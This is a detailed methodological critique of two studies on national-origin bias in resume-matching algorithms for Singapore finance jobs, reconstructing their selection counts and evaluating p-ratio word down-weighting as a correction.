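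Even 90 selections may contain less information than that number suggests, because the same resume can appear on several shortlists. Tf-idf selected Chinese resumes about ten times in 90, when equal rates would give 30. If the nine shortlists were independent, that shortfall would be more than four standard deviations. If all nine contained the same ten people, the experiment would have only one distinct shortlist, and a random one would include at most one Chinese candidate about 10% of the time. Shortlists for nine similar finance jobs will fall somewhere between these cases. A tester should therefore report how many different people the matcher selected as well as the number of selections.

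When Li and colleagues lengthened the shortlist from ten resumes per ad to 15, Word2Vec's match accuracy also changed, falling from 62% to 58%. This implies that 22 of the 45 additional resumes (49%) were qualified, compared with 39% of the whole pool. Reporting both measures at several shortlist lengths takes almost no extra work, since the ranking stays the same.

### Labelling where candidates come from

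Resumes rarely state where someone was born, so a tester has to infer it or ask. Deshpande and colleagues counted candidates as coming from a country if they had their early schooling or first job there, and left out resumes that didn't make the candidate's origin clear.

This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it introduces a bias. The words that reveal a candidate's origin to the researcher, such as the name of a university or a first employer's city, are also words the matcher uses. The Chinese group includes only people whose resumes have strong Chinese markers, so someone who grew up in China but lists only a degree from London and ten years at a bank in Singapore was probably left out. In the toy example in the previous section, five mentions of a city produced a gap five times as large as one mention. A sample chosen for clear markers will therefore probably show a larger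 gap than an employer would see among ordinary applicants.

Li and colleagues don't explain how their program assigned countries, but any program that works from the text will favour the same kind of resume. Their hand check would then have removed some of the less obvious cases.

The samples also leave out most of the people a Singapore employer would consider. Together the three groups make up roughly an eighth of the collection in the 2020 study and a tenth in the 2023 one, and someone born and educated in Singapore belongs to none of them, whatever their ethnicity. Singapore's residents are 74.3% Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9.0% Indian, according to census figures in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026). The low selection rate for Chinese resumes in the 2020 study concerns people who studied or started work in China, so it has little to do with how a matcher would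 treat Singapore's Chinese majority. Some of these people apparently studied or started work in Hong Kong, since "kong" was among the ten most prominent words in the Chinese resumes, and Li and colleagues' sample resume is from an office manager there. Many people from Hong Kong have used English at school and at work, so a tester might want to separate them from candidates from mainland China.

Researchers could avoid this problem by asking candidates where they come from, which would bring in people whose resumes contain few clues to their origin. Alternatively, they could keep the unclear resumes, label them as well as possible and sort all the resumes by number of markers. A gap that shrinks as the markers become fewer would be good evidence that the markers cause it. This comparison would also show how large a gap to expect in a typical applicant pool.

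Tan and colleagues do not need to infer origin. They had a language model write 100 resumes without cultural markers, one for each of 100 real job ads from Singapore, and then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to create 40 versions of each. All versions of a resume have the same work history, so any difference in treatment must come from the additions. These resumes are less realistic, though, because details such as kompang drumming and volunteering at a mosque mark a candidate as Malay much more clearly than most real resumes would. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on stereotypes. A good test of a matcher would use real resumes to measure the gap and edited ones to find its cause.

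### Using the ad's country to stand for the employer

Both teams were interested in employers who favour applicants of their own background. The most direct test would use ads written by Chinese, Indian and Malaysian managers in Singapore, but ads don't usually name their writer, let alone state the writer's origin. Deshpande and colleagues instead used ads from China, India and Malaysia, and treated each ad's country as the poster's nationality. Li and colleagues did much the same.

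An ad for a job in Shanghai is likely to mention Chinese cities, regulators, tax rules and currency, while an ad written by a Shanghai-born manager in Singapore is likely to mention the local ones. These differences can affect a match, so substituting the first kind of ad for the second probably exaggerates the effect of an employer's background. The substitution can also mislabel employers. If a British bank's Mumbai office uses a template from London, the ad counts as Indian but its wording is British.

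The design does fit one real situation, in which a company in China, India or Malaysia searches a database of candidates abroad. That employer might even deliberately prefer people with experience of its country. A tester should choose ads that match the claim being tested. If a vendor sells its matcher to employers in Singapore, the test should use Singapore ads, as Tan and colleagues did.

Three ads per country are also very few. If one of the Indian ads happened to ask for experience in a specialised kind of audit that few of the Chinese candidates had, that ad would supply a third of the evidence on Indian employers, and the result would look like an effect of the country. Li and colleagues used the same three roles in each country, which helps, but two accounting jobs can still differ a good deal. With 30 ads per country, a tester could check whether the differences between countries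 are larger than those between ads from the same country.

### Deciding who is qualified

Errors in judging who is qualified can't change the selection ratio, but they affect match accuracy and matter in deciding whether a gap is justified.

In the 2020 study, the researchers masked the candidates' demographic information, and three annotators then judged every pair. The annotators marked a pair as a match if the candidate had the required education, experience or both, and they accepted overqualified candidates. The majority vote determined the final label. Masking probably didn't hide everything, since a list of former employers often indicates a country.

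The annotators' average kappa was 0.55. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator had marked half of the pairs as matches, two of them would agree by chance 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed on 77.5% of the pairs. With three annotators, about a third of the final labels would then rest on a two-to-one vote. *Finding the right candidate* (Fisher, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) uses a scale on which kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement. A match accuracy of 90% therefore measures how well a matcher predicts the annotators' majority vote, which was often split. Li and colleagues report only that they labelled their pairs by manual review, with no measure of agreement.

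Moderate agreement is common when people judge resumes. Fisher and colleagues asked two experts to sort applicants for clinical research jobs into four levels or "not qualified", and at first they agreed very little about who was qualified. The experts then discussed their disagreements and wrote rules, for example for adding up months of experience and deciding which skills carry over from other jobs. Agreement improved over six batches of 50 resumes, although it stayed only fair for one of the levels. Fisher and colleagues add that reviewers might reject an international candidate over grammar mistakes despite years of relevant experience. If a test for national-origin bias treated such rejections as correct, a biased matcher that rejected the same candidates would look accurate.

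The annotators in the 2020 study disregarded language requirements, so any gap caused by an ad's request for Mandarin looks entirely unjustified. Counting the requirement would make most of the gap look legitimate. Tan and colleagues avoid the choice by excluding ads that require a particular language, which seems the best option when there are enough ads. Otherwise, a tester can label the pairs both ways and report how much the result changes.

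The biggest omission in both studies is the share of candidates in each group who were qualified. If 50% of the Malaysian candidates were qualified for a typical ad and only 20% of the Chinese ones were, a matcher that selected only qualified people, and at equal rates, would have a selection ratio of 0.4. The 2020 data contain a hint of such a difference. "Investment", "research" and "fund" were among the ten or so most prominent words in the Chinese resumes and "accounting" was not, although Deshpande and colleagues found it to be common in the resumes overall. Perhaps more of the Chinese candidates worked in investment, which would put them at a disadvantage for accounting jobs. Match accuracy also fell to 77% when the researchers forced each shortlist to include equal numbers from each country, as one would expect if qualified candidates were unevenly distributed. The drop could equally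 mean that tf-idf is worse at finding qualified candidates among the Chinese resumes.

Both teams could have checked this with their existing labels by computing the usual selection ratio for only the resumes that annotators judged qualified for the ad. If qualified Chinese candidates were still much less likely to be selected than qualified Malaysian candidates, differences in qualification would no longer be a good explanation, to the extent that the labels are reliable.

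### What the plots of clustered resumes show

Both papers plot each resume as a dot coloured by country, and dots of the same colour bunch together. Deshpande and colleagues describe substantial clustering, especially among the Chinese resumes. Li and colleagues describe the boundaries between countries as clear and well defined. These plots are probably the most persuasive images in either paper, but it is easy to read too much into them.

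The method behind the plots, t-SNE, turns vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries into points on a page. It uses the distances between resumes to calculate how likely any two are to be neighbours, then arranges the points so that neighbours on the page match the original ones as closely as possible. When resumes from one country bunch together on the page, their closest neighbours among the original vectors tend to be from that country too. The text therefore contains information about origin, and a matcher could pick it up.

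The plots can't show how strong that information is. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that strongly and weakly separated groups can produce exactly the same plot, because rescaling the distances or adding a constant to their squares doesn't change t-SNE's output. Suppose two resumes from the same country always had a cosine similarity of 0.90, and two from different countries always had 0.30. The plot would have tight, separate clusters. If the second figure were 0.89, the plot would be identical, but the difference in similarity would be 0.01 instead of 0.60.

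The position of an ad on the plot is also an unreliable guide to which resumes it matches. Bergam and colleagues show that t-SNE can't display a point as far from all the others, and that on real data it often places such points inside a cluster. Ads are a different kind of document from resumes, so an ad may not be very similar to any of them and still appear in the middle of the Malaysian dots. The match scores, which the researchers had already calculated, are a better guide.

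Li and colleagues' resume vectors are sums of word embeddings, so longer resumes have longer vectors. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but the Euclidean distance that t-SNE normally uses does not. Unless Li and colleagues scaled the vectors first, some of the clustering may reflect how long resumes from each country tend to be, which doesn't affect the match score.

A tester also can't tell from the clusters alone what caused them. If the Chinese candidates did work more in investment, their resumes would cluster even without any place names. To find out how well origin can be read from the vectors, the tester should measure it in the original space. One option is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each resume's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Another is to train a classifier to predict the country and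 test it on new resumes. Repeating either test among candidates with the same kind of job would help separate origin from occupation.

### Later versions and replications

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) explains Deshpande and colleagues' method but doesn't rerun it. Deshpande's master's thesis, *Raising Both the Ceiling and the Floor* (January 2020), doesn't count as separate evidence, because its abstract describes the same research as the 2020 paper. Li and colleagues' paper seems to exist only in its July 2023 version.

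More recent studies test other technology. *Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems* (Shkajoti, 2026), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, audits a matcher that uses the text embedding model Sentence-BERT for nationality and gender bias. Tan and colleagues also study Singapore, but they test 18 large language models, which read a resume and score it or choose between two candidates. Their groups are Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian, which are not the same categories as in the earlier experiments.

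## Checking whether job ads favour candidates from their own country

Li and colleagues claim that job ads match more often with resumes from the same group, which would be an own-country effect. To check this, a tester needs a table showing how many candidates from each country the matcher selected for each country's ads.

Li and colleagues don't include such a table. Their selection ratios compare the lowest group with the highest, but they don't say which groups these are. They do report match accuracy by country and treat it as evidence of bias. For the Indian ads, match accuracy was 40% for Indian candidates and 80% for Chinese candidates, which they attribute to the matcher selecting more Indian resumes and fewer Chinese ones. But match accuracy is the share of selected candidates who were qualified, so it doesn't directly measure how many candidates the matcher selected from each country.

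### Rebuilding the table

Readers can still work out the counts, because each accuracy figure is a ratio of two small whole numbers. With three ads per country and ten resumes per ad, each row of the table must add up to 30.

For the Indian ads, match accuracy was 0.400 for Indian candidates, 0.800 for Chinese, 0.467 for Malaysian and 0.567 overall. These figures imply that the matcher selected 5 Indian, 10 Chinese and 15 Malaysian candidates. With at most 30 resumes, only 7/15 and 14/30 round to 0.467, and 30 Malaysian candidates would leave none from the other two countries, so 15 were Malaysian, of whom seven were qualified. Accuracies of 0.400 and 0.800 each require the number of candidates to be a multiple of five, so the other 15 split into five and ten. Five Indian and ten Chinese candidates give 2 + 8 + 7 = 17 qualified people, which matches the overall 17/30, while the reverse split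 gives 4 + 4 + 7 = 15.

The same reasoning gives a single answer for each of the other two rows. For the Chinese ads, the fractions are 5/7, 8/12 and 6/11, with 19/30 overall. For the Malaysian ads, they are 5/6, 6/10 and 9/14, with 20/30 overall. The table shows the number of selections, with the number of qualified candidates in brackets.

| Ads from | Indian candidates | Chinese candidates | Malaysian candidates | Total |
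|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5 (2) | 10 (8) | 15 (7) | 30 (17) |
| China | 7 (5) | 12 (8) | 11 (6) | 30 (19) |
| Malaysia | 6 (5) | 10 (6) | 14 (9) | 30 (20) |
| All | 18 (12) | 32 (22) | 40 (22) | 90 (56) |

The bottom row is a useful check because the calculation didn't use it. Li and colleagues give overall accuracies of 0.667, 0.688 and 0.550 for the three groups, which match 12/18, 22/32 and 22/40 to three decimal places.

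### No visible own-country effect

Candidates from the ad's own country received 5 + 12 + 14 = 31 of the 90 places. If the ad's country made no difference, each group would get a third of its selections from each country's ads, so the expected total would be 30 however large or successful the groups were. The Indian ads selected fewer Indian candidates than the Chinese or Malaysian ads did.

A chi-square test compares the whole table with the counts expected if the ad's country made no difference. For each cell, it squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The expected counts are 6 Indian, 10.67 Chinese and 13.33 Malaysian candidates in every row, and the nine results add up to about 1.2. A three-by-three table has four degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a total at least this large about 87% of the time.

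The columns differ much more than the rows. Malaysian resumes made up 28% of the pool but received 44% of the selections. This is an overall group advantage, since they did about as well with Indian ads as with Malaysian ones. Resumes may have scored slightly higher on ads from their own country, but not by enough to change the shortlists. Li and colleagues don't report the scores.

### A probable labelling error

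Li and colleagues also report match accuracies for shortlists of 15, and the same method turns them into counts. For the Indian ads, the longer shortlists contain nine Chinese, 13 Indian and 23 Malaysian candidates. But the shorter shortlists contain ten Chinese candidates, and lengthening a shortlist can't remove anyone, so the headings for Chinese and Indian candidates must be the wrong way round in one of the two tables.

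The mistake is probably in the table for shortlists of ten. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the Indian ads retrieved more Indian resumes and fewer Chinese ones, which fits the counts only if the table's headings are swapped. In their later tables, too, the Indian candidates selected for Indian ads are more often qualified than the Chinese ones.

| Group | Share of pool | Share of selections, headings as printed | Share of selections, headings swapped |
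|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 27% | 20% | 36% |
| Chinese | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| Malaysian | 28% | 44% | 44% |

Swapping the headings changes which group does worst, but not the overall result for candidates from the ad's own country. Their selections become 10 + 7 + 14, which is still 31, and the chi-square total stays the same. On the longer shortlists, own-country candidates took 48 of 135 places, against 45 expected. Chinese candidates did somewhat better on these shortlists with Chinese ads (14 of 45 places) than with the others (19 of 90), but the difference is small and comes from three ads.

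The printed selection ratios don't follow from the counts with either order of the headings. For the pool of 28 Indian, 48 Chinese and 29 Malaysian resumes, the counts give an overall ratio of about 0.47 with the headings as printed and 0.27 with them swapped. Li and colleagues print 0.309, which isn't the average of their three country figures (0.262) either. The counts are more trustworthy than the ratios because they reproduce every accuracy figure in the table.

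### The same resumes on several shortlists

The chi-square test assumes that the 90 selections are independent, but one resume can appear on up to nine shortlists, so as few as five Malaysian candidates could account for all 40 Malaysian selections. If the nine shortlists were nearly identical, the Malaysian advantage could easily be due to chance, since a random shortlist of ten from this pool would include at least four Malaysian candidates about 28% of the time.

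*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example of how repeated measurements can mislead. Suppose a researcher measures two rats ten times each and tests whether their average differs from 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the p-value is 0.287, which is not statistically significant, when the sample is the two rats.

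Repeated selection is common in systems that compare vectors. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes "hubs", which are vectors that lie close to many others and so appear in the results of many unrelated searches. The problem grows with the number of entries in each vector. In *HypRAG* (2026), researchers ran 6,980 searches on 100,000 passages. With one way of building the vectors, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the top ten results of any search. That test used newer technology and a far larger collection than 105 resumes, so the figure doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' matcher.

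Hubs could still explain an overall group advantage. A long resume that covers many ordinary business tasks might have a vector close to the average of all the ads. If several Malaysian candidates happened to have such resumes, they would do well with ads from any country, possibly for reasons unrelated to Malaysia. A tester can check for this by counting how often each resume is selected.

A permutation test is also better than chi-square for checking whether the ad's country matters. *DXSP*, a study of gestures in persuasion, had three observations from each pair of people, so it shuffled the labels of whole pairs instead of single observations. A tester can likewise shuffle the country labels of whole ads. Nine ads can be labelled as three Indian, three Chinese and three Malaysian in 1,680 ways. For each labelling, the tester leaves the shortlists as they are and recounts the own-country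 selections. If the true labels give a higher total than nearly all the others, the ad's country probably matters. Resumes that appear on many shortlists don't distort this test, because they appear on the same shortlists under every labelling.

### A different pattern with tf-idf

The tf-idf results of Deshpande and colleagues are harder to reconstruct, but they suggest that the ad's country did matter for Chinese candidates. With 30 selections per country, the ratio of 0.727 (8/11) for the Chinese ads means a split of 8, 11 and 11, and the ratio of 0.053 (1/19) for the Indian and Malaysian ads means a split of 1, 10 and 19 for each. Chinese resumes received about 10 of the 90 places, and they could only reach 10 with 8 from the Chinese ads and 1 each from the Indian and Malaysian ads.

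If this is right, Chinese candidates got 80% of their selections from Chinese ads, compared with an expected third. Matching by word counts (tf-idf) gave a similar result, with apparently seven of eight selections coming from Chinese ads. Deshpande and colleagues' map of the resumes and ads fits this pattern. But three people selected repeatedly could account for all eight tf-idf selections, so this is weak evidence about Chinese candidates in general.

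It's unclear from the figures whether Indian and Malaysian ads also favoured their own candidates, because a ratio doesn't show which group received 19 places. Depending on which group did, the own-country total could be from 26 to 48 of 90. These counts match the shares that Deshpande and colleagues report for Indian and Malaysian candidates only if one of the two 0.053 ratios is slightly wrong.

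The paper's overall ratios are further off. The printed 0.0723 for tf-idf would mean about three Chinese selections instead of ten. For plain word counts, the paper gives an overall ratio of 0, which is impossible if 9% of the selected resumes were Chinese.

The two studies may differ because tf-idf counts only exact matches between place names. In an embedding, "China" is also fairly close to "India" and "Malaysia", so a mention of one country raises the match scores of candidates from all three, which shrinks the own-country effect. Another possible reason is that Li and colleagues removed the passages about the company from their ads, which probably removed some place names. Testing either explanation would require running both methods on the same resumes and ads.

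### Other explanations for the gaps

Differences in qualifications could explain an overall group advantage, and the rebuilt table shows how large they would have to be. The matcher selected 56 of the 372 qualified resume–ad pairs, or 15%. It selected 22 qualified Malaysian pairs, so if the rate was 15% in every group, there would have to be about 146 qualified Malaysian pairs, or 56% of the 261 Malaysian pairs in the pool. With the headings swapped, the same calculation gives 58% for Indian candidates and 18% for Chinese candidates.

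Such a gap is possible if many of the Chinese candidates worked in a different part of finance, but it is very large for people who applied for similar jobs. The selected candidates provide only weak evidence that the matcher was more lenient towards Malaysians. Among those selected, 55% of the Malaysians were qualified, compared with 68% of the others, but five more qualified Malaysians would have eliminated this difference.

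Relevant local experience, such as knowledge of Chinese tax law, would look like an own-country effect because it helps only with ads that require it. It could explain the tf-idf results for Chinese candidates, but not why Malaysian candidates did so well with Indian ads in the other study.

Employers also care where people have worked, so local experience is hard to dismiss as irrelevant. Oreopoulos (2009), in *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, sent made-up resumes to employers in Toronto and found that replacing foreign experience with Canadian experience made interview requests more likely. For candidates who already had four to six years of Canadian experience, a Canadian degree made no difference. However, names mattered even when everything else was Canadian. Of the resumes with English-sounding names, 16% led to an interview request, compared with 11% of those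 with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names.

Language requirements could hide an own-country effect as well as create one. Many Malaysians speak Mandarin, so a Chinese ad that asks for it could favour Malaysian candidates along with Chinese ones. The row for Chinese ads would then differ less from the other rows. To separate language from origin, a tester therefore needs to know which languages the candidates speak as well as where they come from.

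Finally, the results may depend on which nine ads were used. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the same problem in brain research, where scientists often show many people the same few pictures. Adding more people makes the results more precise for those pictures, but not for pictures in general. Similarly, testing 10,000 resumes against three Indian ads would give a precise result for those three ads, but an employer would learn little from it about Indian ads as a whole.

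### Swapping only the origin markers

A tester can rule out most of these explanations by writing the resumes and ads so that only the origin markers differ. Each resume starts as a description of someone's accounting work, with blanks for the city, university, language and interests. The tester fills in the blanks three times to make a Chinese, an Indian and a Malaysian version with identical qualifications. The tester also writes each ad in Chinese, Indian and Malaysian versions, plus one with no origin markers. The matcher scores every version of the resume against every version of the ad.

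With two countries, the calculation is short. Let s(C, I) be the score of the Indian resume with the Chinese ad, and so on:

Own-country effect = ½ [(s(C, C) − s(C, I)) − (s(I, C) − s(I, I))]

Overall advantage of the Chinese version = ½ [(s(C, C) − s(C, I)) + (s(I, C) − s(I, I))]

The toy scores used earlier for Shanghai and Mumbai give an own-country effect of ½ [(0.997 − 0.872) − (0.872 − 0.997)] = 0.125 and an overall advantage of 0. When the vector for "mumbai" leans towards accounting, the own-country effect is about 0.12 and the Chinese version has an overall disadvantage of 0.0015. If a test had used only Chinese ads, it would have found a gap of 0.12 between the candidates, but we couldn't have told which effect caused it.

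To measure selections as well as scores, the tester needs pools in which each person appears only once. With 90 basic resumes, the tester could make 30 Chinese, 30 Indian and 30 Malaysian in the first round, then rotate the countries over the next two rounds so that every resume appears once in each version. A strong candidate then helps all three groups equally, and so does a resume that is a hub because of its accounting content.

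It also helps to change one kind of marker at a time. Oreopoulos (2011) did this in the full version of the Toronto experiment, which covered 12,910 resumes and 3,225 job postings, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments. Most employers received four resumes. The first had an English name, a Canadian degree and Canadian experience. The second had a foreign name, the third also had a foreign degree, and the fourth also had some or all of its experience abroad. Recruiters said they were worried about language skills, but listing fluency in several languages didn't reduce the gap. Changing the markers separately let Oreopoulos compare the recruiters' explanation with what employers did.

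A resume matcher is much easier to test than an employer because a computer can quickly score many versions of the same resume. Three cities, three universities and three languages give 27 versions. The tester should use several markers of each type, because "Shanghai" may be closer to finance words than the names of other Chinese cities are. The tester should change work experience last, since moving a job from Mumbai to Shanghai can alter a candidate's real qualifications for a Chinese ad.

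Testing whether job ads favour candidates from their own country must involve varying the employer's side as well as the candidate's. Edo, Jacquemet and Yannelis (2019), in *Language skills and homophilous hiring discrimination*, tested for an own-group effect among French recruiters by comparing both recruiters and applicants. Recruiters with European names were more likely to call back applicants with French names. Tan and colleagues swapped markers in resumes for Singapore jobs but did not vary the ad's country, so their design can detect an overall group advantage but not an own-country effect.

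Swapping only markers such as the city and university makes the test less realistic, because it doesn't capture differences in how people from each country write. To test phrasing, the tester could ask people from each country to describe the same work history in their own words and then remove the place names.

### How many selections are enough

A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives the number of independent selections needed to distinguish an expected share p₀ from a different share p₁:

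N = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With three countries and the same number of selections for each country's ads, p₀ is one third. If the own-country share to be detected is 40%, the numerator is about 1.336 and the difference is 0.0667, so N is about 402.

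| True own-country share | Independent selections needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 66 |
| 45% | 133 |
| 40% | 402 |
| 36% | 2,480 |

With 90 selections, Li and colleagues could reliably detect an own-country share only if it was about 48% or higher and the selections were independent. Their table is therefore evidence against a strong own-country effect in their sample, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

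With shortlists of ten, 402 selections would take at least 41 ads. The real number is higher because selections for the same ad tend to resemble each other. If an ad requires Mandarin, for example, all ten selections may favour the same national origin. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the length of the shortlist and ρ is the correlation between selections for the same ad. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 1.9, so the tester needs about 764 selections from 77 ads. Running more versions of a few ads through the matcher would not replace those 77 different ads, even though it could easily produce thousands of selections.

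## Finding and down-weighting the words that signal a country

One way to reduce a national-origin disparity is to change how much each word contributes to the resume vector. If "shanghai" has almost no weight, it can't raise a candidate's match score much, even when the ad mentions Shenzhen. A handmade list of such words would miss many of the schools, employers and phrases associated with a country. Deshpande and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the p-ratio, which a program can calculate for every word, and Li and colleagues adapted it for word embeddings.

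### How the p-ratio works

The p-ratio is a selection ratio for words. It divides how often a word occurs in the group that uses it least by how often it occurs in the group that uses it most:

p(t) = P(t | group that uses t least) / P(t | group that uses t most)

Deshpande and colleagues define P as the share of a group's resumes that contain the word. Suppose "audit" occurs in 20 of 45 Chinese resumes, 30 of 45 Indian ones and 40 of 45 Malaysian ones. Its p-ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, and the Indian figure has no effect. A word that all three groups use equally gets 1, and a word that any one group never uses gets 0.

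Li and colleagues instead use a word's average frequency in each group, so one candidate who writes "Malaysia" ten times counts as much as ten candidates who write it once. This captures the repetition that affects a resume vector, but it also lets a few unusual resumes change a word's p-ratio.

Li and colleagues publish the p-ratios of seven words. "Management" (0.966), "finance" (0.900) and "business" (0.863) are close to neutral, and "audit" (0.574) is in the middle. The three place names, "shanghai" (0.144), "india" (0.065) and "malaysia" (0.021), have the lowest ratios. A ratio of 0.021 means one group used "malaysia" about 48 times as often as another.

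### Which words carry origin

Seven words are a small sample, and the three with low values are easy to guess. Li and colleagues also associate foods and activities with national origin but report no p-ratios for them, although their program had calculated one for every word in the resumes.

*Invisible Signals* (Buyreu Real, 2025) compares types of words more systematically. It uses 834 resumes donated by people in Europe, who also reported whether they saw themselves as foreign in the country where they lived. Buyreu Real sorted the words into five types and trained a small language model to predict each person's answer from only some of the types. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and weight the local and foreign groups equally.

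| Words left in the resume | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Places only | 0.64 |
| Proper nouns only | 0.55 |
| Connecting words only | 0.51 |
| Occupations only | 0.45 |
| Skills only | 0.42 |
| All five types | 0.63 |
| All except places | 0.54 |
| None (control) | 0.56 |

Place names alone predicted the answers as well as the whole resume did, and without them the model did no better than the control, which was supposed to receive only empty texts. A model that receives only empty texts has to give everyone the same answer, but the control correctly identified 67% of the local group and 46% of the foreign group, so some text must have been left in. Because of this, and because each score is the best of at least ten runs, the 0.08 advantage of place names over the control is uncertain.

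Some ordinary job words also differed between the groups. "Bachelor" and "administrator" were more typical of the foreign group, and "degree" and "manager" of the local group. A p-ratio would pick up these differences and a list of place names would miss them, but they were small. Among the 100 most distinctive words, the 30 place names accounted for more than half of the total difference, and the 41 occupation words for about a fifth.

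In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German resumes from 30 real job-matching profiles, using 40 German and Turkish names for each profile, so that the name changed but the career stayed the same. After the names were removed, a classifier could still reliably tell male from female versions, but it found only weak traces of ethnicity. This is consistent with the idea that places and career history carry most of the information about origin. The study doesn't show how Turkish and German applicants differ when they write their own resumes.

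None of these tests isolates food or hobbies. Tan and colleagues came closest, but they found that a line listing languages was enough for a model to identify ethnicity, and they didn't test the models on hobbies without that line. The claim about shared interests may well be true, but nobody has measured how much those interests affect a match score.

### Two ways to reduce a word's weight

The simpler correction multiplies each word's contribution by its p-ratio:

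R̃(d) = Σ fᵢ · W(tᵢ) · p(tᵢ)

"Shanghai" then keeps 14% of its weight and "management" keeps 97%. The version for tf-idf, which Deshpande and colleagues call fair-tf-idf, multiplies each tf-idf value by the p-ratio in the same way. (Their printed formula leaves out the rarity factor, but their description includes it, as does the formula in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*.)

This down-weighting also cuts the weight of "audit" by 43%, although the word is useful for choosing accountants, and it gives words that everybody uses more influence relative to the rest. Deshpande and colleagues found that some filler words regained the weight that tf-idf had removed, and Li and colleagues make the same complaint about "degree", which appears in many resumes and gives little information about any of them.

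The second correction replaces the p-ratio with an S-shaped function of it:

weight(t) = σ(λ(p(t) − τ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The weight is 0.5 when the p-ratio equals τ, and λ sets how steeply it rises around that point. With λ = 50, words with p-ratios well above τ keep almost all their weight, and those well below it lose almost all of it.

| Word | p-ratio | Weight with τ = 0.4 | Weight with τ = 0.6 |
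|---|---|---|---|
| management | 0.966 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| finance | 0.900 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| business | 0.863 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| audit | 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| shanghai | 0.144 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| india | 0.065 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| malaysia | 0.021 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For "audit" with τ = 0.6, the weight is σ(50 × (0.574 − 0.6)) = σ(−1.3) = 0.21. Raising τ from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't affect the place names, which are already removed at 0.4, but it removes most of the weight from "audit", which describes the job.

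The size of the correction also depends on whether it is applied to the ad. In the earlier toy example, the Shanghai and Mumbai accountants' scores for the Shenzhen ad differed by 0.125. Suppose all three cities have a p-ratio of 0.144 and "audit" has 0.574. Multiplying by the p-ratio only in the resumes cuts the gap to 0.033. Multiplying in the ad as well cuts it to 0.009, because each comparison between two city names is then scaled down twice. With the S-shaped function and τ = 0.4, the gap disappears either way. Deshpande and colleagues reweighted both resumes and ads. Li and colleagues give a formula for resumes but don't say what they did with the ads.

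### Results with word embeddings

Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with each correction, using λ = 50 and τ = 0.4 for the S-shaped one. The overall selection ratio for Word2Vec rose from 0.309 to 0.782 with either correction, just below the four-fifths line.

| | Uncorrected | p-ratio | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, Indian ads | 0.165 | 0.216 | 0.189 |
| Word2Vec, Chinese ads | 0.292 | 0.429 | 0.637 |
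| Word2Vec, Malaysian ads | 0.330 | 0.875 | 0.802 |
| **Word2Vec, all ads** | 0.309 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Word2Vec, match accuracy | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.689 |
| GloVe, Indian ads | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.252 |
| GloVe, Chinese ads | 0.371 | 0.713 | 0.473 |
| GloVe, Malaysian ads | 0.302 | 0.544 | 0.891 |
| **GloVe, all ads** | 0.428 | 0.640 | 0.760 |
| GloVe, match accuracy | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.644 |

The Indian ads hardly changed with either embedding. Rebuilding the counts from the match accuracies, as in the previous section, helps show why. With the plain p-ratio, accuracy for the Indian ads was 0.375 for Chinese candidates, 1.000 for Indian, 0.500 for Malaysian and 0.533 overall. Two sets of counts fit these accuracies: 8 Chinese, 4 Indian and 18 Malaysian candidates, or 16 Chinese, 6 Indian and 8 Malaysian. Only the first also gives the reported accuracy of 0.600 for Chinese candidates across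 all nine ads.

The next table shows how many Indian, Chinese and Malaysian candidates (in that order) Word2Vec selected. The uncorrected column uses the previous section's counts with the Indian and Chinese headings swapped.

| Ads from | Uncorrected | p-ratio | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10, 5, 15 | 4, 8, 18 | 5, 6, 19 |
| China | 12, 7, 11 | 10, 14, 6 | 8, 15, 7 |
| Malaysia | 10, 6, 14 | 9, 13, 8 | 9, 13, 8 |
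| All | 32, 18, 40 | 23, 35, 32 | 22, 34, 34 |

The biggest change is that Chinese candidates received almost twice as many places, which brought their share of places much closer to their 46% share of the pool. The selection ratio calculated from the whole table rises from 0.27 before correction to 0.66 with the p-ratio and 0.60 with the S-shaped function. These corrected ratios are lower than the published 0.782, but the improvement is large, and random selection would average only about 0.75.

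The overall ratio doesn't show how the results changed for the Indian ads. Malaysian candidates already had half of the places, and the correction raised their number from 15 to 18, while the number of Indian candidates fell from ten to four. The word "Malaysia" can't be the reason, because it had lost 98% of its weight. Better qualifications don't seem to be the reason either, since only nine of the 18 Malaysians were qualified, compared with all four Indians. The Malaysian resumes may have shared other vocabulary with these ads, or a few of them may have had vectors that matched one of the three ads particularly well.

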